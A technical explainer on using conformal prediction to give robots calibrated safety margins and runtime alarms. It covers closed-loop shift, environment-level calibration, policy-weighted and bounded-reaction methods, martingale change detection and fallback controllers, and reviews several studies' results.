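Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin in normal conditions and then made the task harder without recalibrating. They added noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model, and narrowed the permitted airspeed band to 2%. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs that satisfied the rule.

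| Conditions | Learned policy alone | With a limit on throttle changes | With the conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeded in seven more runs than the policy alone, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It succeeded in four more runs than the simple throttle limit, which could be due to chance. The calibration data came from normal conditions, and Beirami and Islam do not establish a limit on the shift, although they describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. The margin's target coverage is only 70% for a single step. The shield reads the airspeed from simulated instruments, so the experiment does not test camera-based perception.

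### What safety requires besides coverage

Even if the error set always contains the true state, the filter still needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Its braking distance from 2 m/s grows from 1 m to 2 m, and the extra metre is more than three times the margin for its position error. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) addresses the related problem of unknown motion noise by combining barrier functions with adaptive thresholds.

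A safe action must also exist. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem assumes that the planner finds a path at every step. Suppose the total risk is 5%, but the planner does this in only 80% of runs. All the large prediction errors could occur in that 80%, so the robot could violate the safety constraint in up to 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%, of those runs. The theorem gives no guarantee for the other 20%.

Finally, the coverage has to apply to the situations the robot reaches. Yang and colleagues achieve this by covering every state in the workspace, but only for the sensor noise in their simulator. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests using robust conformal prediction to allow for differences between simulation and reality, which again requires a limit on the shift. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not influence the pedestrians, but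 acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the robot comes too close to someone.

### When the sets are too wide

Large error sets can leave a robot unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Replanning helps because predictions for the near future have smaller margins. In the CARLA test, Lindemann and colleagues could not find a path for the whole 30 seconds at once, but they could plan five seconds ahead and update the plan every half second.

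Slack variables also keep a robot moving. Each violation adds a penalty to the planner's objective, so the planner normally respects the constraint and breaks it only if it finds no better option. The robot then carries out the least unsafe plan, but the safety proof no longer applies to that plan. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* instead adjusts the confidence level so that a path through a crowd remains available, with a higher risk of error there.

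Wide sets can also slow a robot down without stopping it. When Beirami and Islam lowered the target airspeed in normal conditions, the engine took 6.3 seconds to settle with the conformal shield and 2.3 seconds with the learned policy alone. Both controllers satisfied the rule, so the shield brought no benefit in that test.

Stopping is reasonable for a warehouse robot alone in an aisle. It is less safe in a crowd, where people may walk into a stationary robot, as they did in Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation. A taxiing aircraft can stop and hand control to a pilot, but one in flight cannot stop, so its controller needs another fallback for when no action is safe across the whole error set.

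## When the robot's own actions change what it sees

A safety margin changes how a robot drives, which changes what its camera sees. Suppose a warehouse robot without a margin passes pallets at a distance of 1 m, and 90% of its network's estimates of their positions are off by at most 20 cm. The engineer adds a 20 cm margin, so the robot passes at 1.2 m, where the pallets look smaller and the network is less accurate. If the margin needed for 90% coverage grows by 5 cm for every extra 10 cm of distance, the robot now needs a 30 cm margin. Recalibrating with a 30 cm margin gives 35 cm, and recalibrating again gives 37.5 cm. The margins approach 40 cm, but each one is too small for the distance at which the robot passes when using it.

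Roboticists call it closed-loop shift when a robot's actions change what it sees. The usual coverage proof fails because the threshold affects the next view, so that view is no longer exchangeable with the calibration views. Repeated calibration may not settle on a threshold. If the required margin grew by 15 cm for every 10 cm of distance, a 20 cm margin would grow to 50 cm, then 95 cm, and keep growing. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that A. E. Binny and Anushri Dixit's 2025 iterative method converges if the feedback is weak enough, but does not guarantee coverage after each update.

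### One score for a whole room

*Perceive With Confidence*, a study from Princeton University, makes the calibration independent of the robot's route by scoring each environment by the largest error from any viewpoint. If a detector's boxes must grow by 5 cm to cover every obstacle from the door of a room, by 10 cm from the window and by 60 cm from one corner, the room's score is 60 cm, even if the robot's usual route never passes that corner.

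This score depends on the room and the detector but not on the route, so the guarantee holds for any policy, as long as the new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The guarantee could fail if the policy also chose the rooms, for example by avoiding crowded ones.

The Princeton team calibrated in simulation. They placed one to five chairs at random in each of 400 8 m × 8 m rooms and ran a pretrained 3D object detector, 3DETR, from a fixed set of 2,000 viewpoints. This gave 800,000 combinations of room and viewpoint, which would be very hard to collect in real buildings.

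The team aimed to cover all visible obstacles in 85% of new rooms. They wanted this to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average, which with 400 rooms meant calibrating for about 89% average coverage. This enlarged each box by 0.73 m on every side, so the box around a chair 0.5 m wide became almost 2 m wide. The team also calibrated the detector for 85% coverage averaged over rooms and viewpoints, which required enlarging the boxes by only 0.02 m. An appendix gives the two enlargements as 0.75 m and 0.05 m. Most viewpoints therefore need almost no enlargement, and the large margin is needed for the worst ones.

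### Shrinking the boxes while driving

Boxes this large could block much of a room, so the robot shrinks them as it moves. It keeps a location marked as occupied only if each new view marks it too. Suppose a chair stands between 2.0 and 2.5 m along a wall. One view gives a box from 1.2 to 3.1 m, and a view from the other side gives one from 1.5 to 3.4 m. The overlap, from 1.5 to 3.1 m, still contains the chair because both boxes do.

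If a single view missed the chair, the filter would permanently remove the chair from the map. The filter is therefore safe only if every view along the route is correct. The environment-level guarantee provides this, but 85% coverage per view does not.

The guarantee applies only to objects in the camera's view. To avoid hidden objects, the planner stays inside space that the robot has seen to be free and enters only states from which it can still avoid a collision.

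### Tests in simulation and with a real robot

With the environment-level margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, although it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives. Using 200 of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the detector and the other 200 for calibration reduced the enlargement to 0.64 m, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and success fell to 76%.

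To test the effect of closed-loop shift, the team varied how strongly the planner favours getting closer to the goal. The last column of the table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the visited viewpoints differ from the calibration ones.

| Calibration | Weight on the goal | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision | Shift in viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
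| Average over viewpoints | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Average over viewpoints | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Whole rooms | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Whole rooms | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

Calibrating on whole rooms clearly worked better, but closed-loop shift explains only part of the difference. Calibration averaged over viewpoints allows 15% of views to be wrong, and a robot takes many views on each run. If each run had 20 views that failed independently at that rate, 96% of runs would contain at least one miss even without any shift. Changing the planner isolates the effect of the shift better, but misses rose only from 54% to 64%, which could be chance with 100 rooms. The team associates a larger shift with more collisions, yet collisions fell from 14% to 2%.

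The team then tested both margins on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in 30 real chair layouts. With the 0.73 m margin, the robot stayed safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%). With the 0.02 m margin, it marked part of a chair as free space in every trial and hit a chair in 15. The difference in safe trials is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% rate runs from about 73% to 98%, so the result is compatible with the guaranteed 85% but does not confirm it.

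The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these trials. The calibration rooms were simulated and had one to five chairs, while the real layouts had four to eight. Some of the real layouts were also designed to include narrow paths or hidden goals. The proof requires calibration from every viewpoint, but the team used 2,000, and the robot's camera can end up between them. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, so it does not cover people.

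The large margin could also block narrow passages. Some layouts had gaps of about 1.8 m between chairs, and the enlarged boxes reduced these gaps to 0.3 to 0.4 m before the filter narrowed the boxes.

### Weighting by the policy's own probabilities

A margin based on the worst viewpoint is larger than necessary if the robot rarely goes there. An engineer can instead weight each calibration example by how much more often the new policy leads to it than the old one did, as is done for covariate shift. These weights are usually hard to estimate for images, but here the engineer may know them, because the engineer programmed the policy.

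Suppose a robot passed a pillar on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10% under the old policy, and passes on each side equally often under the new one. Calibration runs that went left get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and those that went right get 0.5/0.1, or 5. What happens after each choice has the same probability under both policies, so those probabilities cancel when the weight is calculated. The engineer can therefore compute the correct weights without knowing how people react to the robot.

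However, the weights multiply over successive decisions. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to make each of 50 choices, the weight of the whole run is about 9,100. Weighting also cannot help on the right side if the old policy always went left.

Ordinary weighting also assumes that the new policy does not depend on the calibration data. A policy that uses a conformal margin does depend on it, because the margin is computed from the calibration scores. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of dependence under the name feedback covariate shift. Its main application is protein design, where a model trained on known proteins is used to choose which new ones to make, but it also lists vision-based driving as an example.

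For each labelled example, Fannjiang and colleagues' method calculates what the model would have chosen if that example had been the new one, and bases the weight on that choice. With exact weights, this restores the coverage guarantee under feedback covariate shift. In general, the method requires training a separate model for every combination of example and candidate answer. With 384 proteins and 111 candidate values, it would require 385 × 111 = 42,735 models. Fannjiang and colleagues used a type of linear model for which 385 are enough.

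The paper also describes a version that needs less computation and uses separate data for training and calibration. Once the model is fixed, the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift. But this works only if the calibration data do not influence the new inputs, so this version does not remove the feedback when a robot's margin comes from those data.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a sequence of choices, each of which depends on all the data so far. The method weights each of the n+1 examples by the probability that it came last, given the set of examples but not their order. Unless the data are exchangeable, calculating these weights means adding up the probabilities of all possible orders.

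If the policy's probabilities are known and only the inputs shift, many terms cancel, but the amount of computation still grows quickly. With 100 initial examples and five later choices, the calculation has about 101 × 102 × 103 × 104 × 105 terms, or 11.6 billion. A robot that makes ten decisions per second would make those five choices in half a second. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights from only the last few choices. Using the last two reduces the number of terms to 104 × 105 = 10,920, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

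Prinster and colleagues tested the approximation on protein design and on active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled. It kept the target coverage over 70 steps of active learning, while ACI and unweighted conformal prediction lost coverage. In protein design, some intervals were infinite because the model selected proteins too unlike those in the calibration data. Restricting the model's choices kept the intervals finite and maintained coverage. They see a general conflict: "To control is to change, but statistics requires consistency." They did not test the method on robots.

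### Bounding how strongly others react

Another approach limits how much the scores can change when the policy changes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply this to a car near a pedestrian. The pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car but wait if the car accelerates, so recordings made with a slow car don't show how people behave around a faster one.

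Their method proceeds in episodes.

1. Start with a margin large enough to be safe, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Drive with this margin several times and record what pedestrians do.
3. Compute a conformal threshold from the largest prediction error in each run.
4. Choose a new plan and margin. The margin must be at least the threshold plus the furthest that the change of plan could move a pedestrian.
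5. Repeat from step 2 with the new plan.

The extra term in step 4 is a constant multiplied by the largest change in the car's control commands. With a valid constant, each new plan is safe at the target rate, with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. The constant depends on how strongly pedestrians react, which the engineer has to know or bound. The constant can also grow quickly with the length of the run, since a difference in position that grows by 10% per step becomes more than a hundred times larger in 50 steps. A pedestrian's decision may also be abrupt. If a slightly faster car makes someone wait instead of cross, a tiny change of plan changes that person's position by several metres, which no reasonable constant covers.

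Cherenson and Panagou extend the idea to teams of robots, where changing one robot's margin can alter the paths of all the others. Errors within a team are therefore dependent, so each mission counts as one calibration example for each class of robot, such as drones or ground vehicles. If a mission has five drones and can tolerate one failure, its score is the fourth smallest of the drones' scores. If that score is within the margin, at least four drones stayed within it.

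For a single class of robot, the rule for moving from the current margin r to a new margin r′ is

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|,

where q is the threshold measured with the current margin and κ limits how much a mission's score can change for each unit of change in the margin. In the pallet example, κ is 0.5. If the engineer starts with a margin of 100 cm, q is 70 cm, and the smallest permitted new margin is 80 cm. The next two are 67 and 58 cm, and the sequence approaches 40 cm. Each of these margins is large enough for the views it leads to, unlike those at the start of this section.

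A large κ makes the updates slow. The rule lets the margin shrink by at most 1/(1+κ) of the gap between r and q, which is 9% for κ = 10.3. If κ is 1 or more, the margin cannot grow. When no new margin satisfies the rule, the method returns to the initial margin, so that margin must be known to be safe.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method in three simulated tasks, with a coverage target of 90%.

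| Task | Robot classes | κ | Missions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load | Light and heavy drones | 0.11 and 0.32 | 5 × 500 | 99.9% and 96.1% |
| Flying and driving in formation | Ground vehicles and drones | 9.4 and 10.3 | 10 × 300 | Above 90% for both |
| Tracking a target | Ground vehicles and drones | 1.6 and 11.6 | 10 × 300 | Above 90% for both |

With κ set to zero in the formation task, coverage fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles. Coverage for the drones also fell below the target when each drone updated its own margin without allowing for changes in the others. These comparisons suggest that feedback between margins and behaviour was strong enough to affect coverage.

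Cherenson and Panagou derive κ only for the load-carrying task, from the controller's equations and known limits on the disturbances. For the other two tasks, they state the values without deriving them, so the guarantee there depends on unproven numbers. The heavy drones' margin shrank only from 1.5 to 1.48 newtons after 2,500 missions. In the formation and tracking tasks, each update has a 90% confidence level for each class. Over ten updates, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all ten margins are valid.

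### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what an engineer must know for each method and what it costs.

| Method | Required knowledge | Changes it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole environments (*Perceive With Confidence*) | True obstacle positions in representative environments | Any route among fixed obstacles | A margin set by the worst viewpoint |
| Policy weights (Fannjiang and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues) | The probabilities of the old and new policies' choices | Choices that the old policy sometimes made | Heavy computation and sometimes infinite sets |
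| Bounded reactions (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, Cherenson and Panagou) | A limit on how much scores can change, and a safe initial margin | Reactions by people or other robots | New runs for every update |

For a robot among fixed shelves, calibrating on whole environments is probably the best choice, because the engineer can later change the planner without recalibrating. Policy weights are better suited to a few random choices between known routes than to continuous steering. Around people, the reliability of a bound on their reactions depends on how well the engineer understands their behavior. ACI doesn't require this knowledge, but it needs feedback during operation and controls only the long-run miss rate.

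An engineer can also avoid the circularity by testing a fixed margin instead of computing a new one. In the pallet example, the engineer could set the margin to 40 cm, run the robot with it, and count the runs in which an error exceeds 40 cm. The test runs come from the same policy that the robot will use. If 29 independent runs contain no such error, the engineer can be 95% confident that the margin holds in at least 90% of runs, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. The engineer does not need to know the policy's probabilities or how people will react, but the test runs must be representative of later ones. If the margin fails, the engineer has to choose another and test it on new runs, using a stricter criterion to allow for the repeated attempts.

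## Alarms that tell when calibration no longer holds

A margin that passes every test can still become too small later, for example when dust builds up on the camera. An alarm can signal that the robot's perception has become unreliable. Conformal prediction can calibrate such an alarm, but the engineer has to choose which error to limit. Calibrating on normal data limits the rate of false alarms and calibrating on examples of danger limits the rate of missed dangers, but neither guarantee implies the other.

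### False alarms and conformal p-values

Suppose an engineer gives each camera image an anomaly score, which is higher the less the image resembles the training images. Nine images from normal operation score 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1, and a new image scores 2.4. The conformal p-value of the new image is the fraction of all ten scores, including its own, that are at least 2.4. Three of them are, so p is 0.3. In general,

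p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score)/(n+1).

If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, p is at most α with probability at most α. An alarm that sounds when p ≤ 0.1 therefore sounds for at most 10% of normal images. In the example, it sounds only for scores above 3.1. Prediction sets follow the same rule, since they contain every candidate answer with a p-value above α.

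The false-alarm rate applies to each image separately, so at ten images per second, a 1% rate allows an average of one false alarm every ten seconds.

This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches, because the proof uses only normal images. If the network misjudges distances at glass doors, and images of those doors score about 1.5 because they look like ordinary corridors, the alarm misses all of these errors while its false-alarm rate stays at the guaranteed level. Even a random score would satisfy the guarantee by raising an alarm for 10% of normal images and 10% of dangerous ones.

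### Calibrating on dangerous situations

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) limits how often a warning system misses danger. In the paper's driver warning system, a network predicts the paths of nearby vehicles, and the score is the smallest predicted distance to another vehicle. A situation counts as unsafe if the actual distance later falls below a threshold.

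Suppose an engineer has recorded 19 unsafe situations, and the largest predicted distance among them is 14 m. The system warns the driver whenever the predicted distance is 14 m or less. If a new unsafe situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, there is at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance that its predicted distance exceeds all of theirs and the system gives no warning. Luo and colleagues' algorithm is slightly more conservative and needs at least 20 examples to meet the same 5% limit. They recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low.

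The calculation uses only dangerous situations, so the engineer can record them on purpose. The guarantee also holds if danger becomes more or less frequent, as long as the dangerous situations themselves stay the same.

The 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues use a formula that requires about 600 unsafe examples to establish with 95% confidence that one particular cut-off misses at most 5% of dangers. By direct calculation, 59 are enough if the examples are independent and the engineer sets the cut-off at the largest predicted distance among them. The miss rate then exceeds 5% with probability at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

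Luo and colleagues tested the system on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, using about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. They took one trajectory from each scene to avoid correlated examples. Over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within its bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

They also tested an alarm for failed grasps, using a network's predicted probability of success as the score. With a miss limit of 5%, the alarm missed 5% of failures and sounded for 11% of successful grasps. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% and sounded for 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the alarm sounded for 90% to 95% of successful grasps. A poor score therefore leads to false alarms when the guarantee limits misses, and to missed failures when it limits false alarms.

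Most alarms can be false when danger is rare, even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

### Learning danger from a person who stops the robot

Luo and colleagues' method requires a formula that defines danger. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* instead relies on a person to watch the robot, usually in simulation, and stop any run that looks unsafe. The robot's state at that moment is recorded as an "error state". In operation, an alarm sounds whenever the robot's state comes within a distance r of any error state.

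To find r, the engineer measures the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, r is the 21st smallest of these distances, since ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21. The same 25 states both define the unsafe region and calibrate its size, so none have to be set aside. A refined score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

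The guarantee covers whole runs. On average, at most 20% of the runs that a person would have stopped pass without an alarm. An alarm at the moment the person would have stopped the run also counts as a success, so the person has to stop runs early enough to leave the robot time to react after the alarm.

The Stanford University team that developed the method tested it on a simulated drone that uses a camera to steer through a gate. One member watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The team reduced each image to 400 numbers and calibrated the alarm on 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. The average miss rate stayed within its limit for all four ways of reducing the images that they compared. Principal component analysis, a simple statistical method, gave fewer false alarms than CLIP or a neural network trained for the purpose.

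### Betting against exchangeability

The alarms above judge each image or state separately, so they can overlook a small change that persists. A conformal test martingale combines the evidence from many p-values into one number, which works like a gambler's money. The number starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by a factor. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the factor

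1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With b = −1, the factor is 1.5 − p. If the gambler has 8 and the next p-value is 0.1, the new amount is 8 × 1.4 = 11.2. If the p-value is 0.8, the amount falls to 8 × 0.7 = 5.6.

While the data remain exchangeable, the p-values, each given a small random adjustment, are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor then averages 1, so the expected amount stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the amount ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely, however long the robot runs.

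If conditions change so that the p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.2, the amount typically grows by about 40% per step and climbs from 1 to 100 in about 14 steps. But before the change, it typically shrinks by about 4% per step, because a few lucky runs keep the average at 1 while most runs lose money. After 1,000 normal steps, the amount is typically around 10⁻²⁰, and the alarm takes about 150 steps to detect the change. After 10,000 normal steps, it takes about 1,360.

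*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay of standard martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper proposes starting a new bet at every step and adding up the results, with weights that sum to at most 1. This keeps the limit on false alarms and includes recent bets that have not had time to shrink. If the method also learns its score from the data, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation with a fixed score, restarting made the typical delay for the latest change about 350 times shorter.

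Another option is to accept occasional false alarms and only require a long average time between them. The table shows the average delays, in labelled examples, that Prinster and colleagues measured on three non-robotic datasets after the relation between input and truth changed. They compared their martingales with tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track the rate of missed answers directly.

| Dataset | Martingale, 1% chance of a false alarm | Miss-rate test, 1% | Martingale, average of 20,000 steps to a false alarm | Miss-rate test, 20,000 steps |
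|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were three to five times faster under the stricter false-alarm limit, but had little or no advantage on two of the datasets under the looser one. A robot that receives one labelled example per second would need about two to three minutes to detect a similar change. Such an alarm can detect a deteriorating camera but is too slow to prevent the first collision.

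Correlated video frames also cause false alarms, even in constant conditions. Using only one frame per drive avoids this but makes detection much slower.

### Ignoring mild shifts

A standard martingale reacts to any change that affects the scores, including harmless ones. In one of Prinster and colleagues' tests, the alarm sounded after the inputs shifted, even though coverage stayed above its 90% target. Their system, WATCH, therefore calculates p-values with the weights used for covariate shift, which a classifier estimates during operation. An alarm then means that the relation between input and truth has changed or that the weights fail to correct for the new inputs.

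WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which signals when to start estimating weights and helps identify the cause of an alarm.

| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Severe covariate shift |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on small photographs with altered brightness. When they applied the mildest alteration to fewer than half of the images, the standard martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the strongest level, with 70% of the images altered.

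The limit on false alarms holds only if the weights are correct and each new example depends on which examples came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition in a later version of the paper, after finding that their original theorem was wrong without it. A robot can easily violate this condition because its next view depends on its latest position.

### Which alarms need labels

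An alarm that requires the true answer at every step is of little use on a robot that rarely receives it. The table compares what each alarm requires.

| Alarm | Labels for calibration | Labels in operation |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of an anomaly score | None, but the images must be normal | None |
| Warning system (Luo and colleagues) | Which situations became unsafe | None |
| Alarm learned from human stops | When a person stopped each run | None |
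| Martingale on inputs only | None | None |
| Martingale on prediction errors, including WATCH's weighted one | True answers | True answers |

### What the robot does after an alarm

If the change is slow, the engineer can collect new labels and recalibrate or retrain the network. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes retraining when a martingale passes a chosen value. In its tests on wine-quality data, the martingales grew fastest for the model that lost the most accuracy.

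A drone that suddenly loses its obstacle detector over a busy road must respond immediately, but it cannot simply land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore has the controller compute two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera, while the fallback plan uses only sensors that still work when the camera network fails. The fallback must end in a state where the robot can remain safe without the camera, such as on the ground away from the road. Both plans begin with the same action, so the robot can still switch to the fallback after taking it.

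To calibrate the alarm, the engineer runs trials with an accurate reference measurement and switches to the fallback as soon as the perception error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. The anomaly score at that moment becomes one calibration example. Because each run supplies at most one, similarity between frames of the same run does not matter. Luo and colleagues' algorithm then sets the cut-off. If deployment matches the trials and a safe fallback exists at the start, the probability of an unsafe run is at most

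δ + 1/(m+1),

where δ is the chosen error rate and m is the number of recorded failures. If conditions differ, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the state, its estimate and the anomaly score at the first failure.

Sinha and colleagues simulate an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a network trained on clear mornings. Without a fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs after rain began. They report that the calibrated system kept its safety guarantee with few false alarms. In a separate simulation, a drone with a fallback plan aborted its landing when its vision failed, while a drone without one crashed. The drone had a perfect alarm, so this result supports the fallback plan but not the conformal calibration.

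The Stanford team tested a backup controller on a real drone. When the planned path enters the unsafe region, the controller steers the drone towards a previously recorded safe flight. The team had first compared this response with others in simulation, using 25 error states, a permitted miss rate of 10% and 50 runs per method.

| Response | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Switch to the backup controller | 14% |
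| Always plan around the unsafe region | 32% |
| Penalize paths through the unsafe region | 30% |
| Switch to a controller that minimizes a learned risk estimate | 50% |

Always avoiding the region caused a closed-loop shift. The drone's routes changed, and collisions then clustered at obstacle corners that the region did not cover. The backup controller avoids such a shift until the first alarm, but it does not always prevent a collision. If it had prevented one after every alarm, collisions should have occurred in at most about 5% of runs (0.10 × 52%).

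In 30 real flights, the drone avoided some of the earlier unsafe behaviour, such as flying through a ladder. The team gives no failure rate for these flights. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights did not test camera-based perception.

### Failures that the alarm cannot see

An alarm that limits missed dangers has the same weakness as the prediction sets it monitors, because it is also calibrated on past data. The Stanford team showed this by changing where the simulated drone started, and therefore which obstacles it hit. The alarm's miss rate stayed close to the permitted 5% when the calibration data included collisions with both groups of obstacles, even in unequal numbers. When the data included only one group, the miss rate rose as collisions with the other group became more common.

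A martingale tests whether the future resembles the past, so it does not need to assume this. But it can only detect changes that affect its scores. For example, a martingale on prediction errors could detect the warehouse's switch to smaller but otherwise identical pallets, while one on the inputs would miss it.

Alarms built from the network's own features can also miss confident errors, as scaled margins do. Suppose an engineer has recorded 100 dangerous situations and allows a miss rate of about 5%. If four of them involve glass doors whose scores are no different from those of ordinary corridors, the alarm can miss all four and still meet its target. If ten do, it has to catch at least five of them, and because the scores are so alike, it would also sound for about half of all normal images.

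The alarm needs a signal that differs between a glass door and an open corridor, such as the distance measured by an ultrasonic sensor, whose sound waves reflect off glass. More calibration data would not separate the two groups.
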